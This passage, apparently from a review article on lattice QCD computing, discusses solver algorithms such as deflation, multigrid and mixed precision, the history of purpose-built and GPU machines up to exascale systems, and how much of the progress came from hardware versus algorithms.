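Deflation handles the low modes separately. The program first finds them, at least approximately, and solves the equation for them directly, which is easy because there are few of them. The iterative solver then handles the rest. Suppose the eigenvalues of D range in size from 0.001 to 1, and the program treats everything below 0.05 separately. The condition number for the iterative solver falls from 1,000 to 20. Halving the quark mass would double the condition number without deflation but hardly change it with deflation.

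The number of low modes grows in proportion to the volume, so finding them all on a large grid takes too long. Lüscher's solution uses the fact that low modes look alike over short distances. A program can take a few dozen approximate low modes, cut them into pieces along the boundaries of small blocks, and combine the pieces freely. The combinations reproduce the uncomputed low modes well.

Multigrid solvers apply the same principle repeatedly. Each block becomes a single site of a coarser grid, and that site stores a few numbers recording how much of each pattern the block contains. Iterating on the fine grid removes errors that vary from site to site, and solving on the coarse grid removes the low modes with far fewer unknowns. If the coarse equation is still slow to solve, the program makes an even coarser grid. Engineers had used multigrid since the 1970s for problems in which the slow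 errors are smooth and averaging over neighbours captures them. In a gluon field the slow patterns are irregular and differ from one configuration to the next, so an adaptive solver finds them by iterating for a while on an equation whose solution is zero and keeping whatever error remains. Working versions for the Dirac operator appeared only in the late 2000s.

The program has to repeat or update this preparation when the gluon field changes. In the measurement stage, it can reuse the preparation for many solutions on the same stored configuration, but during HMC the field changes at every step. In the fifty-year review by Gross and colleagues (2022), Carleton DeTar wrote that multigrid had been shown to help generate configurations for only one common quark formulation, Wilson-clover. Multigrid solvers for staggered and domain-wall quarks were newer, and he left open whether they would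 help generate configurations.

Mixed precision is a simpler way to reduce computing time. A processor can move and multiply 32-bit numbers about twice as fast as 64-bit ones. The solver does most of its iterations in 32 bits, occasionally recomputes the residual in 64 bits, and continues from there, so the final answer is as accurate as if it had used 64 bits throughout. Each iteration is faster but the number needed stays the same, so the speedup is about the same for heavy quarks as for light ones.

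One method can reduce the gain from another. A technique from the 1990s starts each solution from a combination of earlier ones, and its inventors reported at least five times fewer matrix multiplications. Urbach and colleagues gained no more than 20 per cent from it, because it works best when successive steps are short and their method had lengthened the steps between the hardest solutions. The technique also made the motion less exactly reversible. HMC requires reversibility, and restoring the accuracy used up part of the saving.

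### The Berlin Wall redrawn

Physicists summarised this progress by redrawing the Berlin Wall plot, which shows the computing time for 1,000 independent configurations against the ratio of pion to rho mass. Urbach and colleagues used a 24³ × 40 grid with a spacing of about 0.08 fm. Their results were consistent with computing time rising as the inverse fourth power of the pion mass, instead of the sixth, but were too imprecise to settle the exponent. They considered a mass ratio of 0.3 feasible even with the sixth power, and with the fourth the physical ratio of 0.18 also looked attainable. They added that their box, 1.9 fm wide, was too small for such light pions.

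Clark's version a year later covered several types of lattice quark and scaled all the data to the same grid. For all the improved algorithms, computing time depended much less on quark mass than the Berlin formula implied. Staggered quarks, which had seemed to need a lot of computing time with the R algorithm, now needed about as much as Wilson quarks. Clark had the same reservation about the small box, and thought that simulations at the physical point were not yet possible but no longer far off.

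*Lattice QCD: a critical status report* (Jansen, 2008) gave a new formula for the computation a simulation needs, which grows as the inverse of the quark mass raised to a power between one and two. For Wilson quarks of 20 MeV in a 3 fm box at a spacing of 0.1 fm, it gives about one teraflop-year. The Berlin formula gives about 18 for the same case, if 20 MeV corresponds to a pion mass of about 335 MeV. At the real quark mass, about 3.5 MeV, the new formula gives between 6 and 33 teraflop-years and the Berlin formula gives 3,300. The reduction therefore grows from roughly 20-fold to between 100-fold and 600-fold. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because Jansen described his exponents as very uncertain.

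With deflation, Jansen's curve was almost flat down to a quark mass of about 5 MeV. But the measurements behind it stopped at about 20 MeV, so the flat part at lighter masses was an extrapolation, as the Berlin Wall had been. The simulations under way were better evidence. In 2001, simulating pion masses below 300 MeV had seemed completely infeasible. By 2008 several collaborations were working well below that, in boxes of 2.5 fm or more, and some were starting simulations at or near the physical point. Jansen gave algorithms the most credit for this, ahead of new machines and better formulations. Boxes wider than 4 fm and spacings below 0.05 fm still required too much computing time.

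### Small tests understate the gain

The published comparisons at more than one quark mass show the same tendency.

| Method, compared with plain HMC | Grid | Gain, heavier quark | Gain, lighter quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass preconditioning (Hasenbusch) | 64², two-dimensional model | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Mass preconditioning with time scales (Urbach and colleagues) | 24³ × 32 | 2.1 (66 MeV) | 7.4 (34 MeV) |
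| Rational HMC with several fields (Clark) | 24³ × 32 | 2.0 (66 MeV) | 6.7 (34 MeV) |

The last two rows share a baseline, so they are not independent evidence, but the reason for the pattern is clear enough. Each method adds some work, such as solving an extra equation, but weakens the dependence on quark mass. With heavy quarks, the extra work uses up much of the saving. Someone who had tried mass preconditioning only at Hasenbusch's heavier mass would have seen a 16 per cent improvement and might reasonably have dropped it. Tests that take little compute are still useful if they cover several masses. The two masses in his toy model already showed that the gain grew as the quarks got lighter, though not how large it would become.

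Several of the ideas were also proposed long before they were used successfully. For Schwarz's procedure the gap was more than 130 years, and multiple time scales took thirteen years, from 1992 to 2005, to reach their full value with light quarks. Lack of computing power explains part of the delay, since the methods matter most for quarks that few people had the computing power to simulate. But some ideas also depended on others. Multiple time scales needed a way to make the most computationally demanding force small, which Hasenbusch supplied in 2001, and rational HMC needed the multi-shift solver. Once these pieces existed, progress was quick. Mass preconditioning went from a two-dimensional model to production runs in about two years.

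None of these methods did much to reduce the number of trajectories between independent samples. Urbach and colleagues measured this number at three quark masses, but their errors were too large to show whether it rose as the quarks became lighter. More recent work mainly aims to reduce it, including attempts to train neural networks to propose new configurations.

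## The machines, from home-built processors to exascale GPUs

Better algorithms reduced the arithmetic in a simulation, but it was still far too much for one processor. From about 1980, physicists divided the work among many processors running at the same time. For the next 25 years they often designed these parallel computers themselves, because no commercial machine was as fast for the price.

### Cutting the grid into blocks

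The work divides easily because each site and link interacts only with its near neighbours, a property known as locality. A program cuts the grid into equal blocks and gives each block to a node, a processor with its own memory and network connections. Every node runs the same code on its own block and exchanges only the values on the block's surface with other nodes. In Ukawa's idealised account, a hundred nodes can process the same grid in a hundredth of the time, or a grid a hundred times larger in the same time. Tilo Wettig writes in *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* (2005) that the regular grid makes the pattern of messages uniform and predictable, so designers can tailor the network to it.

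The exchanges take time, and they take more time per site when the blocks are small. A block b sites wide contains b⁴ sites and has eight faces of b³ sites each, so a node needs data from 8/b outside sites for each of its own. That ratio is 0.5 when b is 16, 2 when b is 4 and 4 when b is 2.

Larger grids would keep each node's block large, but physicists in the early 2000s mostly wanted to simulate lighter quarks on a grid of about the same size. Boyle, Jung and Wettig, in *The QCDOC supercomputer* (2003), considered 32³ × 64 points adequate for most purposes. HMC trajectories have to run one after another, so a machine can finish a chain sooner only by spreading each trajectory over more nodes. Dividing a 32³ × 64 grid among 8,192 nodes leaves each node a block of only 4⁴ sites. Measurements are independent of one another, so they can run on loosely connected computers.

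### Waiting for data

Sending a message takes a fixed time, the latency, plus a time proportional to the message's length. Messages between small blocks are short, so the latency matters most. Norman Christ, in *Computers for Lattice QCD* (1999), worked through an extreme case with blocks of 2⁴ sites. A processor doing 500 million operations a second would need 10 microseconds to apply one type of Dirac operator to half the sites in its block. It would also have to send sixteen separate messages, and the best latency on Myrinet, a fast commercial network, was 5 microseconds. The messages would therefore take 80 microseconds, eight times as long as the arithmetic.

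Steven Gottlieb measured the effect on a cluster of 32 ordinary PCs at Indiana University. One PC alone ran at 118 megaflops (million operations a second) on a block of 4⁴ sites. When all 32 worked together on blocks of that size, each ran at only 9. With blocks of 14⁴ sites, the drop was much smaller, from 70 to 44.

Memory bandwidth is another limit, even within a single node. To apply Wilson's version of the Dirac operator at one site, a processor reads eight link matrices of 18 real numbers each and eight neighbouring quark vectors of 24 each, and writes one vector of 24. That makes 360 numbers, or 1,440 bytes at 32 bits each. The arithmetic takes about 1,320 operations, so the processor does roughly one operation per byte it moves.

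Processor speed grew much faster than memory speed. According to Lippert's *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD* (2003), an Intel 486 could do about one operation in the time it took to fetch one number from memory, while a Pentium 4 could do between 10 and 20. Wettig reported that on one cluster with two processors per board, the second processor was "essentially useless" because the first already used all the memory bandwidth.

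Small blocks help here because a block that fits into the fast memory on the processor chip avoids the slow external memory. They also put more strain on the network, so a good design has to balance memory and network demands. Physicists therefore compare machines by sustained speed, the speed a real program achieves, as well as by peak speed, which assumes that the arithmetic units never wait.

### Home-built machines, 1980 to 1998

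In 1980, commercial computers made little use of parallelism, but microprocessors had become cheap enough for a university group to buy. In the slides for a 2024 talk, *The co-evolution of HPC computing and LQCD*, Christ estimated that combining parallelism with cheap microprocessors promised a hundredfold gain. By 1985, groups at Columbia, Caltech, Fermilab, IBM, Edinburgh, Rome and Tsukuba were building parallel machines.

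The first Columbia device was three hand-wired circuit boards that multiplied SU(3) matrices for a small PDP-11 computer. The boards made the PDP-11 twenty times faster, or twice as fast as the VAX 11/780, which Guralnik and colleagues had found could barely handle a lattice large enough to hold a proton. In 1985 the group completed a 16-node machine for $150,000, with a peak speed of 256 megaflops. Each node had an Intel 80286 to control the work and separate chips for arithmetic, and it could read its neighbours' memory as quickly as its own. The machine updated a link in 65 microseconds, compared with 80 for a Cray-1 supercomputer and 15 for the newer Cray X-MP. A 256-node version followed in 1989, with a peak speed of 16 gigaflops (billion operations a second) and a sustained speed of 6.7 gigaflops.

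Other groups also added fast arithmetic chips to commercial processors. The first APE machine, which Nicola Cabibbo and Giorgio Parisi's group completed in Rome in 1988, had a peak speed of 1 gigaflops, according to Ukawa. Donald Weingarten's group began building GF11 at IBM in 1983. It reached 11 gigaflops and later ran for a year to compute hadron masses. QCDPAX, built in Tsukuba, Japan, reached 14 gigaflops. By the end of the 1980s, parallel machines had caught up with conventional supercomputers. The next APE machine, APE100, reached 100 gigaflops in 1994.

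CP-PACS, which the Tsukuba group built with Hitachi, began operating in 1996. It had 2,048 processors, based on a commercial design with extra registers that let long streams of numbers flow in from memory. Its peak speed was 0.6 teraflops (trillion operations a second), and lattice programs sustained about half of that. In November 1996 it ranked first on the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers.

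Columbia took a cheaper route. In 1993 the group began QCDSP, aiming for 0.8 teraflops for $3 million, according to *The status of US Teraflops-scale projects*. Each node was a 4.5 × 7.5 cm card holding a digital signal processor, 2 megabytes of memory and a chip the group designed. This chip fetched data from memory in advance and linked the node to its eight neighbours in four dimensions, matching the grid. *The 1 Teraflops QCDSP computer* puts the cost at about $4 million for parts and $1.5 million for salaries, for 20,480 processors at two sites. The project won a Gordon Bell prize for price-performance in 1998.

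Columbia's 8,192-node QCDSP machine also ran late. *QCDSP: A status report* gave October 1997 as the planned completion date, but *QCDOC: A 10-teraflops scale computer for lattice QCD* reports that the machine began running in April 1998. One lesson Christ drew later was to aim for gains of 10 to 100 times, because hardware projects take longer than expected and the finished machine is always slower than planned.

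### QCDOC and Blue Gene

The Columbia group built QCDOC ("QCD on a chip") with IBM and the British collaboration UKQCD. They put nearly a whole node on one chip, including a PowerPC processor, 4 megabytes of memory and the network connections. Network latency was about 550 nanoseconds, which Boyle and colleagues put at less than a tenth of Myrinet's. The nodes formed a six-dimensional mesh, and software could use the two dimensions beyond the lattice's four to divide the machine among several users.

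The group also wrote its own operating system, which ran one program at a time and never interrupted it to schedule another. They designed it this way because some lattice programs made all the nodes wait for one another every 22 microseconds, so a few nodes pausing for background tasks would have delayed the rest.

By 2005, three large QCDOC machines were running, one in Edinburgh and two at Brookhaven, each with a peak of about 10 teraflops. When each node held a block of 4⁴ sites, programs reached 39 to 47 per cent of peak speed. Wettig also describes a test on a fixed grid of 16⁴ sites, in which doubling the number of nodes more than doubled the speed when the blocks became small enough to fit in the on-chip memory. Three production jobs whose blocks were too large to fit ran at about 35 per cent of peak.

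IBM's Blue Gene/L used the same type of processor core as QCDOC and a similar mesh of nearest-neighbour links, in three dimensions. Alan Gara, who had worked on QCDSP and QCDOC, led the transfer, and several former Columbia students and postdocs took part. Blue Gene/L led the Top500 from 2004 to 2007. Ukawa writes that QCDOC gave rise to Blue Gene/L, while Krieg and colleagues say only that people widely believe QCDOC inspired it. IBM sold Blue Gene for many kinds of research, so lattice QCD influenced general scientific computing through it.

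### Why purpose-built machines won, and then lost

The published prices per unit of sustained speed show how large the advantage was. The figures before 2005 come from Christ, and the later ones from Wettig.

| Machine | Type | Year | Price per sustained megaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-PACS | Built with Hitachi | 1996 | $73 |
| QCDSP | Purpose-built | 1998 | $10 |
| Three PC and workstation clusters | Commodity parts | 1998–99 | $18 to $106 |
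| QCDOC | Purpose-built | 2005 | $1.1 |
| apeNEXT | Purpose-built | 2005 | €1.2 |
| Jefferson Lab cluster | Commodity parts | 2005 | $2.2 |
| Blue Gene/L | Commercial | 2005 | about $2 |
| SGI Altix, Munich | Commercial | 2007 | about €5 |

The comparison is rough because QCDSP worked with 32-bit numbers and CP-PACS with 64-bit ones. Wettig also had to guess Blue Gene's price, at $2 million a rack, because buyers were not allowed to disclose it. Physicists who built their own machines still clearly got more for their money, because they could leave out features that only other users needed and spend the savings on more nodes and a fast network. Commercial supercomputers had to run many kinds of program reasonably well, which made them expensive for any single kind.

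By 2005, however, PC clusters had come within a factor of two of QCDOC, and they matched it in programs that could use 32-bit numbers. Millions of PC buyers had paid for the development of the processors in these clusters, whereas a lattice QCD project had to spread the cost of designing a chip over a few tens of thousands of units. This was still bearable for QCDOC, whose design cost about $2 million, or $44 for each of the roughly 45,000 chips installed, compared with a price of around $360 per node. But design costs were rising, and a mistake could be expensive. An error by the chip manufacturer delayed apeNEXT, the last of the APE line.

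Christ says Columbia stopped building its own machines because the group could not raise enough money to design the next chip. It joined IBM's Blue Gene/Q project instead. Physicists from Columbia and Edinburgh designed the part of the chip that connects the processor core to the rest of the system, and IBM tested the design with lattice QCD programs before any hardware existed. Such partnerships depended on the company's plans. Christ lists two others, with Thinking Machines and later with Intel, as failures.

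### Gaming cards

The strongest competition came from graphics processors (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games. A GPU calculates the colours of many pixels at once, so it has many simple arithmetic units and very fast memory, both of which lattice QCD needs. Egri, Fodor and colleagues ran lattice programs on cards costing about $500 (*Lattice QCD as a video game*, 2006).

They had to present the calculation as graphics. Each lattice site became a pixel, whose red, green, blue and transparency channels could hold four numbers. A link matrix has 18 real numbers, so it needed five images, and the two spare channels stored the position of the neighbouring site.

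One Nvidia card sustained 33 gigaflops. Its 128 processors ran at 1.35 gigahertz, enough for more than 170 billion operations a second. But each site required 1,440 bytes of data and 1,320 operations, so the memory's 86.4 gigabytes a second could support only about 79 billion operations a second unless the chip reused some of the data. The card was therefore fast mainly because of its memory. At $500, it cost about 1.5 cents per sustained megaflops, about one-seventieth of QCDOC's cost. That price excluded the host computer, and the group had not yet made several cards work together on one grid. Because the card's memory did not correct errors, the group recommended checking results on the main processor.

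The card could handle only 32-bit numbers. Egri and colleagues worked around this limit with the mixed-precision method, using the GPU for the iterations and the main processor for an occasional 64-bit correction. On a 16⁴ grid the solver needed 840 iterations instead of 730, with four restarts, but ran about ten times faster. They attributed a factor of five to the faster card and a factor of two to moving 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

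Nvidia then released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for its GPUs, so physicists no longer had to present their data as images. *Staggered fermions simulations on GPUs* (2010) dates the "real explosion of interest" to this release. Most earlier work had used GPUs only for the solver, but this project ran the whole simulation on them. A group at Boston University developed QUDA, a library of GPU routines for solvers and other compute-intensive parts of the calculation. Existing lattice programs could call these routines, so collaborations did not each have to write their own.

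Relying on CUDA tied most of the field to Nvidia. Bach, Lindenstruth and colleagues (2012), in *Lattice QCD based on OpenCL*, wrote their program in OpenCL, which also worked on other makers' chips. They found GPUs attractive partly because ordinary processors were no longer gaining clock speed and makers were adding cores instead. The industry was moving to the parallelism that lattice physicists once had to build for themselves.

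By 2011, Jefferson Lab had a 100-teraflops GPU cluster. *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale* (2019) notes that experience with this cluster prepared the field for Titan and Blue Waters, two large American supercomputers that opened in 2012 and included GPUs. Since then physicists have mostly applied for time on general-purpose machines and put their design effort into software.

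### The exascale machines

An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, or one exaflops. In November 2025 the Top500 list included four of them, all with GPUs. El Capitan in California led with 1.809 exaflops, followed by Frontier in Tennessee with 1.353, Aurora in Illinois with 1.012 and JUPITER in Germany with 1.000. JUPITER, the first exascale computer in Europe, has about 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia processors each, and used less energy per operation than the other three machines.

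Lattice physicists still have some influence on what computing centres buy, because they use a large share of the time on machines such as JUWELS and Perlmutter. Krieg and colleagues report that two of the 23 benchmark programs used to judge offers for JUPITER came from lattice QCD.

The Top500 ranks computers by Linpack, a test that does a great deal of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Another test, HPCG, uses the conjugate gradient method on a sparse matrix, which is closer to what a lattice program does. On HPCG, Frontier reaches 14 petaflops (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops), about 1 per cent of its Linpack speed. According to Christ, lattice code sustained 16 petaflops on 2,048 of Frontier's 9,472 nodes. That is about 5 per cent of those nodes' share of Frontier's Linpack speed, though the two programs may not use the same precision. The earlier machines QCDOC and CP-PACS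 reached 40 to 50 per cent of their peak speeds. Modern machines are still much faster despite the lower percentage, but much of their arithmetic capacity goes unused.

The network also still limits speed. A European collaboration ran a program with QUDA on LUMI, a Finnish machine with AMD processors, using a grid of 112³ × 224 points. Going from 28 nodes to 112 made the program only about twice as fast.

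### Chips designed for AI

Sales for gaming once paid for the development of GPUs, and sales for AI now do. In mid-2025 one cluster owned by the AI company xAI had the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 processors, compared with about 23,500 of a related type in JUPITER. Training and running AI models mostly requires low-precision arithmetic, so chip makers have devoted more of each chip to it. Nvidia's B200 reaches 40 teraflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), while its successor for AI work, the B300, reaches only 1.2 teraflops. Speed with 4-bit numbers rose from 9,000 teraflops on the B200 to 15,000 on the B300. This 4-bit format can represent only fifteen different values, from −6 to 6, which is far too coarse for a gluon field.

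Lattice QCD can do most solver iterations at low precision, but some steps, such as the accept-or-reject test in HMC, still need double precision. The test depends on changes of order one in the total energy H, and on a 64³ × 128 grid the momentum term alone adds about half a billion to H. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so a change of that size would be lost to rounding.

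In double precision, the Dirac operator requires 2,880 bytes per site. The B200 and B300 both move nearly 8 terabytes a second, enough to sustain between 3.5 and 4 teraflops. The B200 can do ten times that much double-precision arithmetic, but the B300 can do only about a third of it, so its bottleneck would be arithmetic rather than memory.

One response is emulation, which builds a precise multiplication out of several imprecise ones. For example, one can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit multiplications by splitting the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. Multiplying each piece of the first by each piece of the second, shifting the four products by the right number of places and adding them gives exactly 7,006,652. Similarly, a program can split 64-bit numbers into 8-bit pieces and multiply these on the integer units that chip makers added for AI. The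 method needs many more multiplications, but each takes very little energy. Krieg and colleagues cite a demonstration with two to three times as many operations per watt as native double precision.

That demonstration multiplied large dense matrices, which suit these units. The Dirac operator applies a separate 3 × 3 matrix on every link, so the gain there may be smaller. Solving for many sources at once would help, because each link matrix would then multiply many vectors.

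Centres can also choose other chips. AMD has kept double-precision speed nearly level, at 78.6 teraflops on its MI355X compared with 81.7 on the earlier MI300X. The planned Discovery machine in Tennessee and Alice Recoque in France will use AMD processors. Perlmutter's successor, Doudna, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin, for which Krieg and colleagues had no double-precision figure. Lattice programs will therefore have to run well on more than one maker's hardware, and physicists are testing libraries such as Kokkos, which let the same source code run on different chips.

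## How much of the gain came from hardware and how much from algorithms

Lattice physicists have given different explanations for their progress. Wettig's 2005 review of the field's machines said that computing technology had probably contributed most to the growing performance of simulations, and he expected this to continue. In 2008, Jansen called algorithms the major factor in the recent breakthroughs. Wilson credited algorithms, computing power and the larger scale of the research effort in his 2004 talk, without ranking them.

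Wettig, Jansen and Wilson were explaining slightly different things. Wettig meant the whole history up to 2005, Jansen meant the few years in which light quarks became feasible to simulate, and Wilson meant the improvement since 1974 and 1985. Whether they also disagree about facts depends on how much hardware and algorithms each contributed.

### Splitting the gain into factors

The running time of a simulation is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the machine sustains per second. To compare two dates, one first fixes a target: a quark mass, a lattice spacing, a box size and a number of independent configurations. Then

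reduction in running time = (old operations / new operations) × (new speed / old speed)

The ratio of operations is the gain from algorithms, and the ratio of speeds is the gain from machines. A group may have a faster machine because it spent more, so it helps to split the ratio of speeds into speed per dollar and dollars spent.

The gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so their shares of the total make sense only on a logarithmic scale, and the simplest way to calculate them is to count doublings. If algorithms contribute a factor of 8 (three doublings) and machines a factor of 1,000 (about ten), algorithms account for 3 of the 13 doublings, or 23 per cent.

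### Two Columbia machines, 1985 and 2005

Ukawa lists peak speeds of 0.25 gigaflops for Columbia's 16-node machine of 1985 and 10 teraflops for QCDOC in 2005. That is a 40,000-fold increase, or about 15 doublings in twenty years. The ratio of sustained speeds would be similar, since Columbia's machines of 1989 and 2005 both sustained roughly 40 per cent of their peaks.

Part of the increase came from bigger budgets. The 1985 machine cost $150,000, or about $1,500 per sustained megaflops if it sustained 40 per cent of its peak. QCDOC cost $1.1 per sustained megaflops, so speed per dollar rose about 1,400-fold. The remaining factor of 29 came from higher spending, since a 10-teraflops QCDOC cost about $4.4 million at that price. Correcting for inflation would attribute more of the gain to technology and less to spending.

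Urbach and colleagues provide the best comparison of algorithms at a fixed target, between their improved HMC and the plain version. The table combines their ratios with the two measures of hardware. The last row compares the Berlin formula of 2001 with Jansen's formula of 2008, for a 3 fm box with a lattice spacing of 0.1 fm.

| Quark mass | Reduction in operations | Algorithms' share, beside 40,000-fold peak speed | Algorithms' share, beside 1,400-fold speed per dollar |
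|---|---|---|---|
| 66 MeV | 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| 34 MeV | 7.4 | 16% | 22% |
| 22 MeV | 13 (per trajectory) | 19% | 26% |
| 3.5 MeV (physical) | 100 to 600 (from formulas) | 30–38% | 39–47% |

Machines account for more than half of the doublings in every row, which supports Wettig's view of the period up to 2005. But the algorithms' share rises from under a tenth to nearly half as the quarks get lighter, so no single percentage describes the period.

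The measured ratios also have weaknesses. At 34 MeV, a factor of about three comes from needing fewer trajectories between independent samples. Part of that factor reflects the older program's low acceptance rate of about 60 per cent, which depends on tuning as well as method. The ratio at 22 MeV does not account for how quickly the samples became independent.

### Choosing the old algorithm

The table also leaves out any progress before HMC, which dates from 1987. An exact simulation that changes one link at a time takes work proportional to V², where V is the number of sites, while HMC takes work proportional to V^(5/4). If the prefactors were equal, HMC would need about 360 times less work on the 2,592-site grid that Hamber and Parisi used in 1981, and about 17,000 times less on Urbach's grid of 442,368 sites. The 17,000-fold reduction would add 14 doublings to the gain from algorithms,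 enough to make it equal to the gain from hardware.

However, nobody would have run the older method on such a large grid. Physicists in the mid-1980s used approximate methods, such as the microcanonical and Langevin algorithms that Ukawa mentions. Comparing a new algorithm with one that nobody would have used at that size can make the gain almost arbitrarily large.

The last row of the table has a similar problem, because its starting point is an extrapolation. *Cost of QCD simulations with n_f=2 dynamical Wilson fermions* gives another formula for plain HMC, based on timings from the APE100 computer. For the same type of quark and coupling that Urbach's group used, the number of operations for one independent configuration is

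2.3 × 10⁷ × (L/a)⁵ × (1/(a m_π))^2.8

where L/a is the number of points along a side and a m_π is the pion mass in lattice units. For a pion of 485 MeV on a grid 24 points wide, 1,000 configurations take about 0.55 teraflop-years. The Berlin formula gives about 1, which is good agreement. At the physical pion mass on the same grid, the two formulas give about 18 and 1,700 teraflop-years. If the lower figure were right, most of the algorithmic gain at the physical point would disappear.

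The largest algorithmic gain in the table is also the least certain. The exponent of 2.8 is probably too low for light quarks. The same work found 4.3 at a coarser spacing, and theoretical arguments lead to 6. Fits to heavy quarks may also miss a steepening at lighter masses. Urbach and colleagues suspected that even a pion mass of 380 MeV might be too high to show how their own algorithm eventually behaves.

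### The years Jansen had in mind

The same method gives a different answer for 2001 to 2008. According to Ukawa, APEmille, a lattice machine completed in Italy in 2000, had a peak speed of 0.8 teraflops. Jansen reports that machines delivered a few hundred teraflops by 2008. Assuming 300 teraflops, speed increased 375-fold, or between eight and nine doublings. Over the same years, better algorithms reduced the operations needed about 20-fold for quarks of 20 MeV (four doublings) and 100-fold to 600-fold at the physical mass (seven to nine doublings). At the physical mass, algorithms therefore contributed about as much as hardware.

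This comparison overstates the gain from hardware, because lattice groups had to share the large computers of 2008 with other sciences. Speed per dollar rose much less, by a factor of 9 between QCDSP in 1998 and QCDOC in 2005, or perhaps 18 after adjusting for QCDSP's 32-bit arithmetic. By this measure, algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware at 20 MeV and much more at the physical mass, as Jansen thought.

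The next table shows how long a whole machine would need to generate 1,000 configurations at the physical point, in a 3 fm box with a lattice spacing of 0.1 fm, if it sustained 35 per cent of its peak speed.

| | Machine of 2000 (0.8 teraflops) | Machine of 2008 (300 teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2001 | about 12,000 years | about 30 years |
| Algorithms of 2008 | 20 to 120 years | 3 weeks to 4 months |

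The top row relies on the Berlin formula and may be too high, and the bottom row reflects the uncertainty in Jansen's exponents. With those reservations, neither the new machines nor the new algorithms would have been enough alone. Krieg and colleagues likewise write that hardware alone was insufficient to get past the Berlin Wall. If a calculation needed both, there is no good answer to which one made it possible, though one can still ask which grew faster.

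Most of the gain in quenched calculations appears to have come from hardware. Weingarten's group spent a year calculating hadron masses on the GF11 computer. Its results, published in 1993, had errors of around 10 per cent for the heavier particles. The Japanese CP-PACS machine was 55 times faster and spent half a year on a similar calculation, published in 2000, so it used about 27 times as much computing. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, it should shrink about fivefold, to 2 per cent. The actual errors, after extrapolation to zero lattice spacing, were between 1 and 3 per cent. This estimate ignores changes in the grids, but it suggests that better algorithms contributed little.

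Wettig and Jansen therefore differ mainly because they consider different periods and targets. Wettig's forecast, however, covers the years that Jansen described. He expected technology to keep contributing the most, which was at best doubtful for light quarks between 2005 and 2008.

An older forecast missed by more. Jansen quotes a statement from the field's 1989 conference, on Capri, that useful contact with experiment would need both a 10⁸-fold increase in computing power and "spectacular algorithmic advances". Computers then ran at 10 to 100 gigaflops, so this meant at least an exaflops. Realistic simulations arrived on machines only about 3,000 to 30,000 times faster than those of 1989. Better algorithms don't account for the whole difference, because the forecast had already allowed for spectacular advances in them and was also too pessimistic.

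### What the two factors miss

Some gains come from neither hardware nor algorithms, or are credited to the wrong one. Better formulations of the theory, for example, can change what is being computed. Before CP-PACS was finished, its designers estimated running times on a 32³ × 64 grid for two types of lattice quark. *Status of the CP-PACS Project* gives 65, 109 and 187 days for Wilson quarks at pion-to-rho mass ratios of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and 6, 12 and 34 days for staggered quarks. Switching to staggered quarks would have cut the running time on the same machine by a factor of between 5 and 11, though the planned program for them used the inexact R algorithm.

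Improved actions are another example. They add terms to the lattice equations that reduce the errors from the grid, so a coarser grid gives the same accuracy. In the Berlin formula, computation grows as the inverse seventh power of the grid spacing. An action that made 0.1 fm as good as 0.07 fm would need about one-twelfth of the computation with the same solver and sampling method.

Spending also goes beyond the price of one machine. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (2026) describes collaborations that divide the production of ensembles among several supercomputers and then share the results. Comparing single machines leaves out the computing time used on the others and the work saved when a second group reuses an ensemble.

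This method counts better programming as a hardware gain, because it raises sustained speed without changing the number of operations. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) used an automated evolutionary search to optimise the most time-consuming routine in the QUDA library. On an AMD MI300A chip, the search cut the routine's running time by 28.4 per cent, making it 1.4 times as fast, without changing the chip or the mathematical task. The whole program speeds up by less, since it also spends time in other routines.

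### Recent gains on GPUs

Hardware accounts for nearly all of the speedup in one lattice QCD routine. Krieg and colleagues describe a benchmark that multiplies a vector by Wilson's version of the Dirac operator. Programmers wrote the code in 2008 for Nvidia's Tesla chips, where it ran at about 100 gigaflops. In 2025 almost the same code reached about 12 teraflops on a B200, a roughly 100-fold gain in 17 years, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

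Lattice programs are mostly limited by how fast they can get data from memory, so the gain has followed memory speed, as expected. The B200 moves 7.7 terabytes a second, about 90 times as much as the gaming card that Egri and colleagues used in 2006. The benchmark measures the speed of each multiplication, so it can't show any gain from algorithms. A solver that needs a tenth as many multiplications is ten times faster, but each multiplication takes as long as before. The figure is also per chip rather than per dollar.

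A larger recent gain is harder to divide between hardware and algorithms. In *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025), Clark, Hanlon and colleagues calculated how two nucleons interact, which requires quark propagators from every point in space at a given time. Their new program needed up to 240 times fewer node-hours (nodes multiplied by hours) than their earlier one did on Frontera, an American supercomputer without GPUs. They expect a calculation that once took a year to finish in a few days.

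Part of this came from batching, solving the Dirac equation for many sources at once. Clark and colleagues found that it made the solver up to three times faster on the three Nvidia-based machines where they tried it. That leaves a factor of about 80 for the move to GPUs if the whole program gained as much, and more if the rest of the program gained less.

Batching hardly changes the number of operations, though Krieg and colleagues call it an algorithm. The chip reads each link matrix once and uses it for many vectors, so it spends less time waiting for memory. Under the method used here, batching therefore counts as an increase in sustained speed, as does nearly all of the 240-fold gain.

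The gain also depended on new software, because this calculation could not make full use of GPUs without it. Fast GPU solvers had existed for years, but the calculation also needs eigenvectors, which the program uses to smooth the quark fields, and the code for those steps ran only on CPUs. Computing the eigenvectors there took about as long as solving the Dirac equation many times. Storing them to avoid recomputing them required hundreds to thousands of files of several terabytes each. The group wrote GPU code that finds the eigenvectors in a few minutes, at most half the time it takes to read them from disk. Another step, which expresses the quark propagators in terms of the eigenvectors, became ten times faster.

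Node-hours are also hard to compare across machines. A JUPITER node has four combined CPU-GPU chips, while a Frontera node has only CPUs, so the gain per dollar is probably well below 240. The comparison used quarks about twice as heavy as in nature. The group reports an even greater speed-up on a larger grid with physical quark masses.

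## The quenched approximation and the error it hid

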